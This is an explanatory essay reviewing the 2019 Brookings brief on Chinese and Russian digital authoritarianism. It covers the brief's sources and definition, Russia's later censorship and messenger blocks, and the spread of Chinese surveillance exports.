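# "Exporting Digital Authoritarianism": The 2019 Brookings Brief by Alina Polyakova and Chris Meserole

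## What is the brief, and where did it come from?

In August 2019 the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, published *Exporting digital authoritarianism: The Russian and Chinese models*, a policy brief by Alina Polyakova and Chris Meserole. The authors describe how the governments of China and Russia use digital technology to watch, censor and mislead people, and how other governments have bought or copied their methods. They end with five recommendations for the United States and its allies. The brief has twelve pages of text and 106 endnotes. It synthesizes journalism, scholarship and reports by advocacy groups, and contains no original data.

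Polyakova and Meserole define digital authoritarianism as authoritarian regimes' use of digital information technology to "surveil, repress, and manipulate domestic and foreign populations". Because the definition includes foreign populations, it covers Russian disinformation for Western voters as well as Chinese cameras in Xinjiang, the western region where the mostly Muslim Uyghurs live. It applies only to authoritarian regimes, so it excludes a democracy that installs the same cameras. Other researchers define the term differently.

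Polyakova and Meserole argue that China and Russia have built quite different systems but that the end result is "remarkably similar", because each country now has tools that a rising authoritarian can use to repress opponents at home and undermine democracies abroad. The Chinese model is centralised and expensive, with heavy internet filtering and, increasingly, artificial intelligence to analyse camera footage. The Russian model is cheaper and more improvised, and relies on intercepting communications, passing repressive laws, pressuring companies and spreading disinformation.

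The brief opens by disputing the optimism of a speech on internet freedom that Hillary Clinton gave on 21 January 2010, when she was US Secretary of State. Polyakova and Meserole summarise her as arguing that communications technology and the free flow of information would eventually bring more freedom and democracy. They reply that China and Russia have since learned to use the same technology to reduce freedom. Their summary makes Clinton sound more optimistic than she was, because she also warned in the speech that governments could hijack these technologies to crush dissent. But she treated repression as an obstacle to a hopeful trend, whereas Polyakova and Meserole think that without an effective response from democracies, further technical progress may well bring more repression than liberalisation.

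The term "digital authoritarianism" was already in use before the brief appeared. Freedom House, a Washington organisation that grades countries on political freedom, had subtitled its 2018 report on the internet "The Rise of Digital Authoritarianism". In May 2019, three months before the brief, the intelligence committee of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on "China's Digital Authoritarianism". Greitens (2020), in *Dealing with demand for China's global surveillance exports*, quotes the committee's chairman, Adam Schiff, as saying at the hearing that the coupling of innovation and authoritarianism had already spread beyond China. Polyakova and Meserole's main addition was to treat China and Russia side by side, under one definition and with one set of remedies.

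### The authors

Polyakova came to the subject through European politics. She wrote a book on Europe's far-right parties, *The Dark Side of European Integration*, and directed research on Europe and Eurasia at the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank. At Brookings she founded the Project on Global Democracy and Emerging Technology. Her "Weapons of the Weak", which Brookings published in November 2018, is about Russia and "AI-driven asymmetric warfare", in which a state that cannot match its rivals' spending uses cheap AI tools, especially for disinformation.

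Meserole earned two divinity degrees from Yale before working in terrorism research and machine learning. His CV at Brookings lists an explainer on machine learning, two pieces with Daniel Byman on how technology companies should handle terrorism, and "Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma", which the website Lawfare published in November 2018. In the Lawfare piece, he applied the idea of a security dilemma to AI. Such a dilemma arises when one state arms for its own defence and its neighbours arm in response because they cannot be sure its purpose is defensive.

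Polyakova and Meserole had already written together for *Foreign Policy* in May 2018. In "Disinformation Wars", they warned that AI would soon make forged video and audio cheap and convincing, and that Western governments were not ready.

Both have since left Brookings. Polyakova is now president and chief executive of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington institute that works on transatlantic security and technology, according to CEPA's *Alina Polyakova*. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading AI companies set up in 2023 to work on the safety of their most advanced models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Chris Meserole* describes his current work as developing standards for AI safety and evaluation.

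### Its place within Brookings

Every page of the brief after the first has the header "Democracy & Disorder", the name of a project in Brookings' Foreign Policy programme. The project's web page, *Democracy and Disorder*, dates the brief 26 August 2019, though Meserole's CV lists it under September. Most of the project's papers came out on 26 February 2019, and the brief is the latest on the page.

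The brief also goes further than the project did as a whole. Brookings' overview, *Democracy & Disorder*, reports on a year's work by 33 scholars and already presents digital authoritarianism as a new challenge from both Russia and China. But it describes China's effort as mainly domestic and says only that Beijing "in the future may seek to export an authoritarian model". Polyakova and Meserole write that China is already exporting its model. New data do not explain the difference, since their count of the countries that use Chinese surveillance systems comes from Freedom House's 2018 report, which was available before the project's February papers.

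It is safest to call the brief a Foreign Policy publication, although Meserole also worked for Brookings's Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology (AIET) Initiative. The biography at the end calls him a fellow in Foreign Policy, and the brief never mentions AIET. Brookings set up the initiative in 2018 as an institution-wide effort on the governance of new technologies (Brookings, 2025). Meserole, who later directed it, was deputy director in 2019 and 2020. A profile from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, *Dr. Chris Meserole*) describes his research in that period as policies to "arrest the rise and spread of digital authoritarianism", which is also the brief's subject.

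The brief also differs from *A Blueprint for the Future of AI* (2018), the AI series Brookings was running at the time. In that series, scholars from across the institution each examined how AI was affecting their own field, from algorithms that assign pupils to schools to the uneven geography of automation. Polyakova and Meserole start from a kind of government and treat AI as only one of its tools. Much of their material on Russia concerns wiretapping and laws.

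Later Brookings papers on the subject were narrower. *Geopolitical implications of AI and digital surveillance adoption* (Peterson and Hoffman, 2022), also published under the Foreign Policy label, deals mostly with biometric surveillance, which identifies people by their faces, fingerprints, gait or DNA. It discusses Russia, half the subject of the 2019 brief, mainly as the home of three facial recognition and video companies. *Exporting the surveillance state via trade in AI*, a working paper from Brookings' Center on Regulation and Markets, examines facial recognition as a traded good.

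### What the brief draws on

The half on China relies largely on press reports from *The New York Times*, Reuters, *The Wall Street Journal* and others, along with some scholarship on Chinese censorship. The sources vary in quality. For the number of websites and apps that Beijing shut down in early 2019, the brief cites *The Epoch Times*, a newspaper openly hostile to the Chinese Communist Party and founded by practitioners of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

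Three secondary works stand closer to the argument than the rest:

- Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2018*. Six notes lead to this report or its country chapters. One of them supports both of the brief's global counts for China, the number of countries that use its surveillance systems and the number of governments that have sent people to its training sessions.
- Steven Feldstein's article "The Road to Digital Unfreedom", in the *Journal of Democracy* for January 2019. Feldstein argued that AI was helping repressive governments and that China was driving its spread. Polyakova and Meserole cite the article once, for Malaysia and Singapore, though its argument about China is close to theirs.
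- Robert Morgus's chapter "The Spread of Russia's Digital Authoritarianism", in a 2018 collection from the US Department of Defense. Five notes lead to it.

Polyakova and Meserole draw most heavily on Morgus, who had already named four features that set the Russian system apart from the Chinese one: interception of internet traffic, laws that force providers to install the interception equipment, intimidation or capture of companies, and manipulation of information instead of filtering. They reproduce his list in a note, and their Russian model is recognisably the same. They also follow him in arguing that the model might spread easily to other countries because a government can adopt it without a national firewall.

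All five notes in the section on Russian exports cite Freedom House or Morgus, so the claims there have less support than the number of notes suggests. The next paragraph, on Russian information operations against Western democracies, has no notes. This is odd, since Polyakova and Meserole had both written on disinformation and the brief calls it the main focus of Moscow's exports. The claim may still be right, but readers have to look elsewhere to check it.

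### Reception and Meserole's testimony

People who work on democracy promotion and foreign policy were the first to take up the brief. Democracy Digest, a blog of the US government-funded National Endowment for Democracy, summarised it largely in the brief's own words. In December 2019 Kelsey Munro interviewed Polyakova for a podcast of the Lowy Institute in Sydney. Munro (2019), *Exporting Digital Authoritarianism, with Alina Polyakova*, repeats the definition almost unchanged. Polyakova also makes a more hopeful point in the interview, that the democratic part of the internet is an asset worth defending and is more resilient than people think.

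American officials were by then talking in similar terms. Weiss (2020), in *Understanding and Rolling Back Digital Authoritarianism*, quotes US Defense Secretary Mark Esper, who said in January 2020 that China had built a "21st century surveillance state" and was now exporting its facial recognition software. Schiff's committee had said much the same before the brief came out, so the brief should not be credited with this language.

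On 22 July 2020 Meserole testified before the US Commission on International Religious Freedom, a federal body that monitors religious persecution abroad and advises Congress. His main point was that digital surveillance let the Chinese authorities monitor parts of religious life that had been hard to see. They had always been able to suppress public worship in cities, but watching prayer at home or covert meetings in villages had taken too many people. Cameras, phone data and software that logs what people read and write had changed that. He cited a popular Beijing church that the authorities closed after it refused to install cameras inside. He also described software for identifying members of religious minorities from video, and said police were using it even though its accuracy was probably poor.

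Some of his advice was a more specific version of the brief's. Polyakova and Meserole had asked for tighter export controls in general. He now named the product, the photolithography machines that print circuits on advanced chips, and the two other democracies that make them, the Netherlands and Japan. He also made new proposals, such as pressing Muslim allies of the United States to speak out about Xinjiang and making participation in the 2022 Beijing Olympics conditional on an end to mass repression.

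He also redefined digital authoritarianism as the use of these technologies to "consolidate regime power and better ensure regime survival". He dropped the reference to foreign populations, no longer listed manipulation separately, and did not mention Russia. These changes suited a hearing about religion in China, but they also shifted the term's emphasis from who uses the technology to what they use it for.

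### The dispute over the definition

*Promote and Build*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington institute, applies the term "digital authoritarianism" beyond authoritarian regimes. It describes political parties, interest groups and private companies inside democracies adopting the same techniques, and firms in democratic countries selling tools of control to governments that are partly free or not free. The National Endowment for Democracy's *Global Struggle Over AI Surveillance* (2022) likewise treats China as the extreme case of a problem that extends to places where citizens have some political freedom.

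Plenty of evidence supports this wider view. Peterson and Hoffman point out that American police forces use facial recognition, in Detroit for example, and that European police plan to share millions of facial images through a common database. They add that the French company Amesys sold the equipment that Libyan agents under Gadhafi used to spy on journalists. Polyakova and Meserole would not dispute cases like Libya, since they want sanctions on Western firms that supply such regimes, but they have no term for the use of surveillance technology by police in democracies.

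The best argument on the other side is that the same tool does different things under different governments. In *How Authoritarianism Transforms*, a framework for studying digital dictatorship, Schlumberger, Edel and colleagues (2023) insist on starting from what dictators want and only then turning to technology. They argue that dictators need to know what their subjects think and plan, to influence what they do, and to influence what they believe. The brief's three verbs, "surveil", "repress" and "manipulate", match those aims quite closely. They take requests for user data as an example. Internet providers in every country have to hand over data when the law requires it, but in most autocracies the legal process is not independent of the ruler's wish to stay in power, and nobody can enforce a right to privacy. A definition based only on the request would miss this difference.

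Peterson and Hoffman give an even clearer example. In 2017 Huawei gave the French city of Valenciennes 240 cameras capable of facial recognition. French law bans real-time facial recognition, so the city does not use those functions. Naypyidaw, the capital of Myanmar, has 335 Huawei cameras, and the military junta has removed the legal protections against surveillance and search without a warrant. This contrast supports the brief's focus on regimes, but it also exposes a weakness in that focus, because a later government can use the equipment under different rules from those in force when it was bought. A definition that applies only once a regime is authoritarian can't help anyone decide whether to allow a sale before then.

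Polyakova and Meserole run into this difficulty themselves. One of their examples of Chinese exports is Ecuador, which chooses its governments in competitive elections. Under their definition, whether China exported digital authoritarianism when it sold Ecuador cameras depends on what kind of regime Ecuador has. Their recommendation on sanctions replaces this regime test with a test of conduct. It says the United States should designate as digitally authoritarian any regime that "routinely and purposefully" uses mass surveillance "without adequate safeguards and protections". A democracy could be designated under that test. Feldstein devoted a section to a similar distinction, between legitimate and unlawful surveillance, in a Carnegie Endowment report on the global spread of AI surveillance that appeared a few weeks after the brief. The conduct test seems better for deciding whom to sanction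 or what to sell, while the definition at the start of the brief helps explain why the Chinese and Russian governments want these tools.

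## How do the Chinese and Russian systems of control work?

### The Great Firewall and Chinese platforms

The Chinese state controls both the network that carries internet traffic and the sites and apps that people use on it. At the network level, the Great Firewall filters traffic between China and the rest of the world and blocks Facebook, Twitter and Google. In 1996, when only 150,000 Chinese were online, State Council Order No. 195 put the internet under state control. A year later, *Wired* magazine ran an article called "The Great Firewall of China". Polyakova and Meserole write that by 2019 more than sixty agencies shared oversight of the web, although Xi Jinping had also created a Cyberspace Administration that reports directly to him.

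Behind the firewall, the state relies on companies. It closely monitors the social media services Weibo and WeChat, and police often detain dissidents for what they post there. A company that does not comply can have its product shut down. *The Epoch Times* reported that the government shut down over 700 websites and 9,000 apps in the first three weeks of 2019, including some owned by large firms such as Tencent.

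In 2013 Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that China's censors let through criticism of the government but targeted posts that could bring people together to act. FREE Network's *Towards a Russian Internet?* (2026), a briefing from a group of economic research institutes, connects this with an older argument that a dictator who silences everyone stops hearing how badly local officials perform.

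*The Second War with Telegram*, from Re: Russia, an analytical website on Russian politics, describes the isolation created by China's firewall as incomplete and largely dependent on rules and habit. Most people have little reason to bypass the firewall because domestic services meet their needs. Re: Russia's *Whitelists For Dark Times* (2025) treats this as a condition for the Chinese method to work, because people with no interest in politics then choose the convenient, controlled platforms, leaving the minority who want forbidden material isolated on less convenient ones.

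### Cameras, face recognition and social credit

In 2005 two Chinese ministries launched SkyNet, a programme to build a national network of CCTV cameras. Beijing had 800,000 cameras by 2010, and the rest of the country had over 20 million more. The brief cites an NPR report from January 2013 for these numbers, so they are older than they look. The report is also too early to support the brief's next claim, that by 2015 Beijing's police were boasting of 100% coverage.

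In 2015 China's planning agency followed SkyNet with Sharp Eyes, a surveillance project meant to cover all public spaces and leading industries by 2020 and to link the cameras with smartphones and smart televisions. The project had already produced apps that let residents watch the feeds and report anything suspicious. Polyakova and Meserole thought the 2020 goal was far-fetched but still considered the project extraordinary.

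Millions of cameras are of limited use if people have to watch them, but AI can analyze the footage automatically. Face recognition software compares the faces in a feed with a list of wanted people. It can also track a person's movements by finding the same face on several cameras. In 2018, SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, aimed to do this across 100,000 high-resolution feeds at once, but the brief gives no evidence of how close it came.

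The brief's example of success is a concert in Jiangxi province, where software alerted security staff that one of the 60,000 people present was a suspected fugitive. Police arrested the 31-year-old man within minutes. Polyakova and Meserole date the concert to May 2018, but the *Washington Post* article they cite had already appeared on 13 April. A single arrest also does not show how often the software misidentifies people, and only the authorities themselves claim the "thousands" of other captures.

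In 2014, China's State Council announced that the country would have a national social credit system by 2020. Many foreign accounts took this to mean that every citizen would have a single score. Polyakova and Meserole more carefully write that a system able to combine bank data, hospital records, movements and online activity into a single score was "still more an aspiration than a reality", but a few lines later they describe the early local systems as turning online and offline data "into a single measure". The stronger version has persisted, and *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) still lists social credit as an AI system that scores people's behaviour.

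### Xinjiang

When riots in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, left more than 150 people dead in 2009, the authorities switched off the internet and text messaging across the region. Their methods later became much more precise. The police ministry began a "Strike Hard" campaign in May 2014, after a series of attacks by militants from Xinjiang. In August 2016 Chen Quanguo became the region's Party Secretary and brought surveillance methods he had used in Tibet.

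Chen's police built many more checkpoints and fitted them with iris scanners and other biometric sensors. Police could also take Uyghurs' DNA there and force them to install spyware that tracked everything they did online. Compulsory satellite navigation tracked vehicles between checkpoints, and small drones that looked like birds monitored places without cameras. By the time of the brief, the authorities were holding up to a million people in camps and prisons.

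The brief misdates the knife attack at Kunming railway station, which killed 29 people. Polyakova and Meserole place it in June 2014, but it took place on 1 March. Their note cites a Reuters report from June on the charges against four suspects. They list the attack among the violence that led to the May campaign, which began before the date they give.

The brief also leaves out the software that joined all this together, a police system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Sania and colleagues, who compared six AI systems in six countries using published reports and leaked material, say the platform draws on biometric, medical, utility, location and communications data, and even records of second-hand cars. Cameras with algorithms for detecting Uyghurs feed into it, and officials can report that a resident has donated to a mosque. The system uses machine learning for surveillance,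 but crude, simple rules determine whom to detain. Sania and colleagues argue that this combination makes mass detention possible, since a loose rule applied to very detailed data will pick out a great many people.

### How Russia intercepts communications

Russia's internet grew from the bottom up, through many independent providers. The state began monitoring communications long before it started censoring the internet, in 2012 to 2014. By then, more than half the population was online, according to Re: Russia.

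SORM began as a KGB system for tapping telephones, and from 1998 the government adapted it for the internet. A second version covered email and web browsing, and a third, by 2015, covered all telecommunications. Russian law makes every telephone and internet provider install the equipment in its own network. The equipment duplicates the traffic and sends one copy to the intended recipient and the other to the FSB, the domestic security service. The provider does not find out what the FSB has looked at or whose data it was, so it cannot object as it could to an ordinary request for user data.

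Polyakova and Meserole add that several other agencies gained access to SORM after 2012. As an example, they cite a power to block content without a court order, which is different from reading people's messages.

The Yarovaya laws of 2016, a package of counter-terrorism amendments, mattered as much as the equipment, because a copy of an encrypted message is of little use without the key. The laws required telecom companies, social networks and messaging services to store user data for three years and give the FSB access to it. Kolomychenko (2026) explains in *Why Did Messaging App Telegram Fall From Grace in Russia?* that they also required online services to hand over decryption keys when the FSB asked.

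Polyakova and Meserole put the yearly cost of full electronic surveillance in Russia at "130 to 10 trillion rubles". Their conversion, roughly 2 to 150 billion dollars, shows that the first figure should be 130 billion rubles. The top of the range is still 77 times the bottom, so the estimate is weak evidence. They use it to explain why the government had put its money into making SORM more precise instead of filtering everything. Yet they cite a December 2018 BBC report with a headline about a new technology for blocking Telegram, priced at 20 billion rubles, which looks like spending on filtering.

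### Moscow's cameras

The brief describes Russian domestic surveillance as "relatively low-tech", which is hard to reconcile with its own figures for Moscow. The city had about 170,000 cameras, and at least 105,000 of them used face recognition from the Russian firm NtechLab. The section headed "AI-powered Surveillance" is mostly about research budgets, investment funds and conferences organised by the Ministry of Defence, and does not mention the Moscow cameras.

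The Moscow metro introduced a face recognition system called Sfera for paying fares. Sania and colleagues report that by 2022 the police had used it to find and detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. Many people who had protested before also said that police arrested them shortly before major holidays, when no new protest had begun. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts the police and intelligence services from its limits. Polyakova and Meserole were right that Russia was far behind China in AI, but a government doesn't need a leading AI industry to use face recognition against protesters.

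### The Telegram block and the sovereign internet law

Telegram, a messaging app founded by the Russian entrepreneur Pavel Durov, refused to give the state access to its encrypted data. In April 2018 the media regulator, Roskomnadzor, tried to block it. At the time, Roskomnadzor blocked services by giving internet providers a list of addresses to refuse. Telegram kept moving to new addresses, many of them on Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Roskomnadzor blocked at least 18 million addresses in response, disrupting banks, transport and news sites, but Telegram continued to work.

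Polyakova and Meserole concluded that the failed attempt to block Telegram "revealed the limits of Moscow's capabilities", which was true in 2018. Kolomychenko, a journalist who covers Russian technology, writes more specifically that the block failed because not every provider or region had deep packet inspection yet. This equipment examines the traffic itself, so it can recognise a messenger by the pattern of its data, whatever address the data comes from. Kolomychenko writes that the failure pushed the Kremlin to buy it. The Kremlin gave up on the block in 2020, and Telegram became the messenger of choice for Russian officials.

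Vladimir Putin signed the sovereign internet law on 1 May 2019. The law requires providers to install equipment supplied by the state and lets Roskomnadzor take central control of the network in a crisis. It also provides for a Russian domain name system, which translates site names into numerical addresses. Polyakova and Meserole describe these provisions accurately. They expected the law to be "costly if not impossible" to carry out because Russia's network had so many connections abroad.

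Russia has still not separated its internet from the world's, but the equipment has proved very useful for censorship. Russians call the boxes TSPU, short for "technical means of countering threats". Before the law, each provider had to enforce a public blacklist itself. Now Roskomnadzor operates the boxes directly and can block or slow sites that are not on any public list, as Human Rights Watch's *Disrupted, Throttled, and Blocked* (2025) explains.

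Installation ran from 2020 to 2023. The head of Roskomnadzor said in August 2023 that the boxes were on all mobile, broadband and cross-border connections, while Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Continues Creation of Sovereign National Internet* says they filtered 80 percent of traffic that year. Providers that send traffic around the boxes can be fined up to 5 million roubles, and repeated offences can bring up to three years in prison.

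### What Russia has blocked since 2019

Roskomnadzor first used the boxes openly in March 2021, to slow down Twitter. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it blocked Twitter and Facebook on 4 March 2022 and Instagram a week later. Polyakova and Meserole had cited Russians' access to Facebook and Twitter as a difference from China, and that access lasted two and a half years after the brief came out. YouTube became very slow from July 2024. Officials blamed Google's equipment, but Google denied this. Roskomnadzor then blocked the messengers Signal, Viber and Discord. Its register of blocked sites grew from under 200,000 entries at the end of 2021 to 1.2 million in 2025.

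Russia took longer to block the two most popular messengers, WhatsApp and Telegram. In August 2025 Roskomnadzor began to restrict calls on both, calling this a measure against fraud. It slowed WhatsApp nationwide in November and Telegram in February 2026. On 12 February the government announced that it had blocked WhatsApp, according to Dawn's *Russia blocks WhatsApp and Telegram* (2026), and a full block of Telegram followed in the spring.

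The intended replacement is Max, a state-backed messenger from the Russian internet company VK. Max has no end-to-end encryption, and since September 2025 every phone sold in Russia has come with it preinstalled. A law requires the managers of apartment buildings outside Moscow to use it to communicate with residents, and colleges have threatened students who refuse to install it. Officials don't trust it either. *Behind the curtain* (2026), a censorship guide from the independent Russian news outlet Mediazona, relays a report that civil servants and deputies were buying separate phones just for Max.

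Max had 70 million monthly users by December 2025 (The Moscow Times, 2026), but many Russians still use its rivals. The analytics firm Digital Budget estimates that in the year to September 2026, WhatsApp's monthly users on Android phones in Russia fell from 82 million to 57.9 million, while Telegram's rose from 91 million to 114 million (CNews, *Впервые с начала блокировок число российских пользователей WhatsApp рвануло вверх*, 2026). These figures count anyone who used the app at least once in a month, so they are a poor measure of how well it works. In late March, only about one in four attempts to reach Telegram succeeded.

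People get around the blocks with virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt a user's traffic and send it through another server, usually abroad. In a March 2026 survey by the Levada Centre, a Russian polling organisation, 36% of respondents said they used one. Re: Russia estimates that the true figure is above 45%, because some people will not admit it to a pollster. Roskomnadzor can detect the common types of VPN but has trouble with those that imitate ordinary web browsing. The filtering boxes also let traffic through unchecked when they overload, so blocked sites open again for a while. The digital ministry plans to raise the boxes' capacity from 382 to 954 terabits per second by 2030.

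Because people can still reach blocked sites, the Russian authorities have started to block everything except an approved list during mobile internet shutdowns. The first "whitelist", in September 2025, had 57 sites, including Max, the government services portal and the big banks. The official reason for the shutdowns is the threat from Ukrainian drones, but a joint investigation by the news site The Insider and the monitoring project On the Line found that only 78 of 230 regional shutdowns in May and June 2025 coincided with a drone attack. In March 2026 central Moscow had no mobile internet for nearly three weeks.

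The shutdowns continue. The VPN provider Amnezia's map recorded 80 disruptions in 36 regions between 15 September and 20 October 2026, according to *Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown* (Pedler, 2026). Amnezia has a commercial interest in the subject, and its count cannot be compared with On the Line's figure of about 60 a day for July 2025, which comes from users' reports.

### Does Russia still filter less than China?

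The contrast was sound when Polyakova and Meserole drew it. Maria Repnikova, who studies political communication in both countries, drew much the same contrast a few months later in Noubel's *Is Russia getting its model for digital authoritarianism from China?* She said Russia had no Great Firewall and would keep relying on cruder tools than constant monitoring and filtering. A US general also calls Russia's methods "often nontechnical" in the preface to Ahmed, Bajema and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence, China, Russia, and the Global Order* (2019), the collection that contains Morgus's chapter.

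The brief's description of Russia's system is now out of date. Russia filters traffic centrally, in real time, at nearly all of its providers, and blocks most of the large foreign platforms. It still differs from China in how its network developed. *Digital Authoritarianism in China and Russia*, an undergraduate thesis (Howells, 2020), had already named the centralisation of the network and the pace of change as the two biggest differences between the countries. China built its controls while its internet was small, and its people grew up with Chinese platforms. Russia has added a filter to an open network whose users were attached to foreign services and have not taken to Max, the state-backed messenger. Re: Russia finds a closer parallel in Iran, where the government blocked one site after another, people moved to Telegram, and when the government blocked Telegram they moved to VPNs.

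The brief's account of the other half of the Russian model, repressive law and pressure on companies, has proved much more accurate. Polyakova and Meserole presented these methods as a cheaper alternative to filtering, but Russia now uses them to make filtering work. Courts convict providers whose traffic bypasses the filtering boxes. In March 2026 the digital minister told more than twenty large internet companies to shut out VPN users by 15 April or risk losing their place on the whitelist. The FSB has kept banks that refused to install SORM off the same list. Apple removes VPN apps from its Russian store at Roskomnadzor's request.

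The equipment has not been especially expensive either. Mediazona puts the cost of the expansion to 2030 at about $186 million, against the $2.8 billion that the brief reports for "Safe City", a camera programme in the cities that hosted the 2018 World Cup. The political consequences may be harder to bear. InternetUA's *Росіяни почали протестувати проти кремля, але не через війну* (2026) summarises an article by Mikhail Komin of CEPA, Polyakova's institute, in which he argues that the full block of Telegram set off unauthorised protests across the country and objections from part of the elite. The authorities arrested protest organisers, but they also put off a planned charge on foreign internet traffic until the autumn and postponed a compulsory register of mobile phones indefinitely.

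## Do China and Russia export these systems, and with what effect?

### Three meanings of "export"

Polyakova and Meserole use the word "export" for three activities. Companies sell surveillance equipment to foreign governments, governments copy another state's laws and methods, and states run influence operations against foreign publics. Only the first two give a government more power over its own people, so Russian disinformation in the West, an example of the third, is not evidence that Russia's system of control is spreading.

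The brief is least clear about influence operations. Polyakova and Meserole write that Moscow mainly exports disinformation techniques that are "easily bought and deployed by other state and non-state actors". But their examples, the state broadcasters RT and Sputnik and covert online operations, are all Russia's own campaigns, and they name no buyer. Weiss lists social media operations in Sudan, Libya, the Central African Republic, Madagascar and Mozambique that are linked to Russian organisations and companies, but she does not say whether anyone there paid for them.

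### Chinese sales and training

Both of the brief's totals for China come from Freedom House. Its report *The Rise of Digital Authoritarianism* (Shahbaz, 2018) covered 65 countries with 87% of the world's internet users and found that Chinese companies were supplying advanced surveillance tools to 18 of them. Polyakova and Meserole rightly write "at least 18", since the survey left out about two thirds of the world's countries.

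Their figure for training is less reliable. They write that 36 governments held Chinese-led seminars on "new media" or "information management", whereas Shahbaz refers to "representatives" from 36 countries, some of whom were journalists. In May 2018, for example, media officials and prominent journalists from the Philippines spent two weeks in China learning about "socialist journalism with Chinese characteristics". A seminar in November 2017 fits their description better. It was for officials from countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme for financing infrastructure abroad, and they toured a company that sells tools for monitoring negative public opinion in real time.

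It is hard to tell what the visitors do with what they learn. A year after its officials attended a training, Vietnam introduced a cybersecurity law that closely mimics China's. Restrictive laws in Uganda and Tanzania also followed a period of growing contact with Chinese companies and officials. The similarity of the Vietnamese law is good evidence of copying, but Vietnam could have copied China's published law without the training. Weiss cites research by Maria Repnikova, who found that the trainings were meant more to show off China's success than to teach foreign officials its practices.

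The brief's examples of sales are more concrete. In Ecuador, 4,300 cameras in a Chinese-built system sent footage to the intelligence services as well as the police. In Venezuela, the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE worked on the "fatherland card", a national identity card. Carter and Carter's *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (2025) says the card records voting behaviour, party membership, social media use, finances and medical history. ZTE supplied servers for the database and built the payment application. Polyakova and Meserole report that opposition activists feared a Venezuelan version of China's social credit system. Carter and Carter attribute this belief to "many citizens" but cite the brief for it, so the two works are not separate evidence.

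The brief leaves out a stronger case, which *The Wall Street Journal* reported on 14 August 2019, twelve days before the brief was published. Ugandan police had put spyware on the phone of Bobi Wine, a musician and opposition leader, and asked for help using it from engineers at Huawei, the world's largest maker of telecommunications equipment. The engineers shared an office with the police and helped them read his encrypted messages and track his location. Huawei staff gave similar help against journalists in Zambia. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) also notes press reports that Huawei technicians were working directly with security forces in Serbia. These cases are more serious than selling cameras because the supplier's employees took part in the surveillance.

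### How many countries use Chinese systems?

Later researchers found Chinese technology in far more than 18 countries, though they were counting different things. Feldstein (2019), in *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, found it in 63, and Greitens found it in at least 80.

| Source | Countries with Chinese systems | What it counts | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shahbaz | 18 | Surveillance systems with AI and face recognition | 65 countries, June 2017 to May 2018 |
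| Feldstein | 63 | Face recognition, smart policing or city surveillance platforms | 176 countries, mostly sources from 2017 to 2019 |
| Greitens | 80 | Complete policing platforms only | Worldwide, 2008 to 2019 |
| Huawei's 2018 annual report | Over 100 | Huawei's "safe city" products | The company's own customers |

A platform, as Greitens defines it, brings camera feeds, criminal records and other databases together in a command centre. A city that has only bought Chinese cameras does not count, so her definition is stricter than Feldstein's. Her total is probably higher because she went back to 2008 and her team searched in four languages, while Feldstein had one full-time researcher and some volunteers. Huawei has a commercial reason to exaggerate, and it refused to give Greitens a list of the countries it supplies.

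Feldstein also re-examined Freedom House's 65 countries and found Chinese AI surveillance in 47 of them. He presents this as a rise from 18 the year before. A near-tripling in one year probably reflects a wider search more than new adoptions, especially as some of his sources date from 2012. Some of the growth is real, though, since most of the adoptions that Greitens recorded were recent.

All of these counts include lawful uses, and one city's cameras count as much as a nationwide network. The brief's figure greatly underestimated how far Chinese technology had spread. The higher totals support the brief's claim that China sells widely, but they weaken the link with authoritarianism because the buyers include cities in France, Germany and Spain.

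### Does selling the tools remake the buyer?

Weiss, a political scientist who studies China, makes the most important objection to the idea of exporting a model. She argues that China is subsidising and selling technology rather than trying to remake other countries in its image. Governments want the technology for their own reasons, and local politics determines how they use it. She thinks Beijing cares more about its economic and security interests than about whether the governments it deals with were fairly elected. Governments that admire China also don't always do what it wants. A Tanzanian official praised China's "safe" social media, but Tanzania's president still suspended a large Chinese-funded port project because he thought the terms exploitative.

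This objection applies more to the brief's language than to its evidence. Polyakova and Meserole acknowledge in a note that China's ideological ambitions are disputed, and none of their cases depends on Beijing wanting more dictatorships. But they write that Xi's government has "aggressively pushed" its technology through the Belt and Road, which emphasizes China's supply of the technology over other governments' demand for it.

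Greitens found evidence for both supply and demand. Countries that matter strategically to China were more likely to adopt its platforms, and so were countries with high crime rates. A country's level of democracy made little difference. Both supply and demand were present in the Philippines in 2018, when the government agreed to a system of 12,000 cameras from Huawei and a Chinese partner. Officials wanted to cut crime by 15% and response times by 25%. The system cost 20.31 billion pesos (close to $400 million), of which a Chinese state bank lent 19.11 billion. Legislators objected on privacy and security grounds. Greitens adds that the buyers are often mayors and governors, who must show results before an election and may know little about national security.

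Weiss was too optimistic about Southeast Asia. In February 2020 she named Myanmar as a country that had become more liberal, and a year later its army seized power. But her wider point still holds. Ecuador, which installed its Chinese system in 2011, began investigating its abuses after voters chose a new government in 2017. A change of government altered how each country treated its equipment, though both had a Chinese supplier.

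Chinese companies also have competitors. Feldstein found American AI surveillance technology in 32 countries, with IBM in eleven, Palantir in nine and Cisco in six. The Japanese company NEC was in 14, and French, German and Israeli firms were also important suppliers, but Huawei led with 50 countries. Weiss notes that repressive governments often buy from several sources. Saudi Arabia uses Huawei, Google, Amazon and the British company BAE. Polyakova and Meserole want sanctions on Western companies that supply such governments, but they mention none of these companies when they describe how the technology spreads, which makes China's share of the trade look larger than it is.

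### What happened in countries that bought from Huawei

In 2020, Greitens called rigorous evidence on the effects of Chinese platforms abroad "thin to nonexistent". Weiss had earlier explained that researchers would need to account for how countries that buy surveillance tools may already differ from those that don't, and to estimate what would have happened without the purchase.

Carter and Carter tried to do this with 153 Huawei projects, worth about $1.6 billion, in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. They used generalised synthetic control, which estimates how each recipient would have developed without Huawei. They first identified shared trends among countries without such projects. They then measured how closely each recipient had followed those trends for at least five years before its first project, and used this to project its path forward. They took the gap between this projection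 and what happened as the effect.

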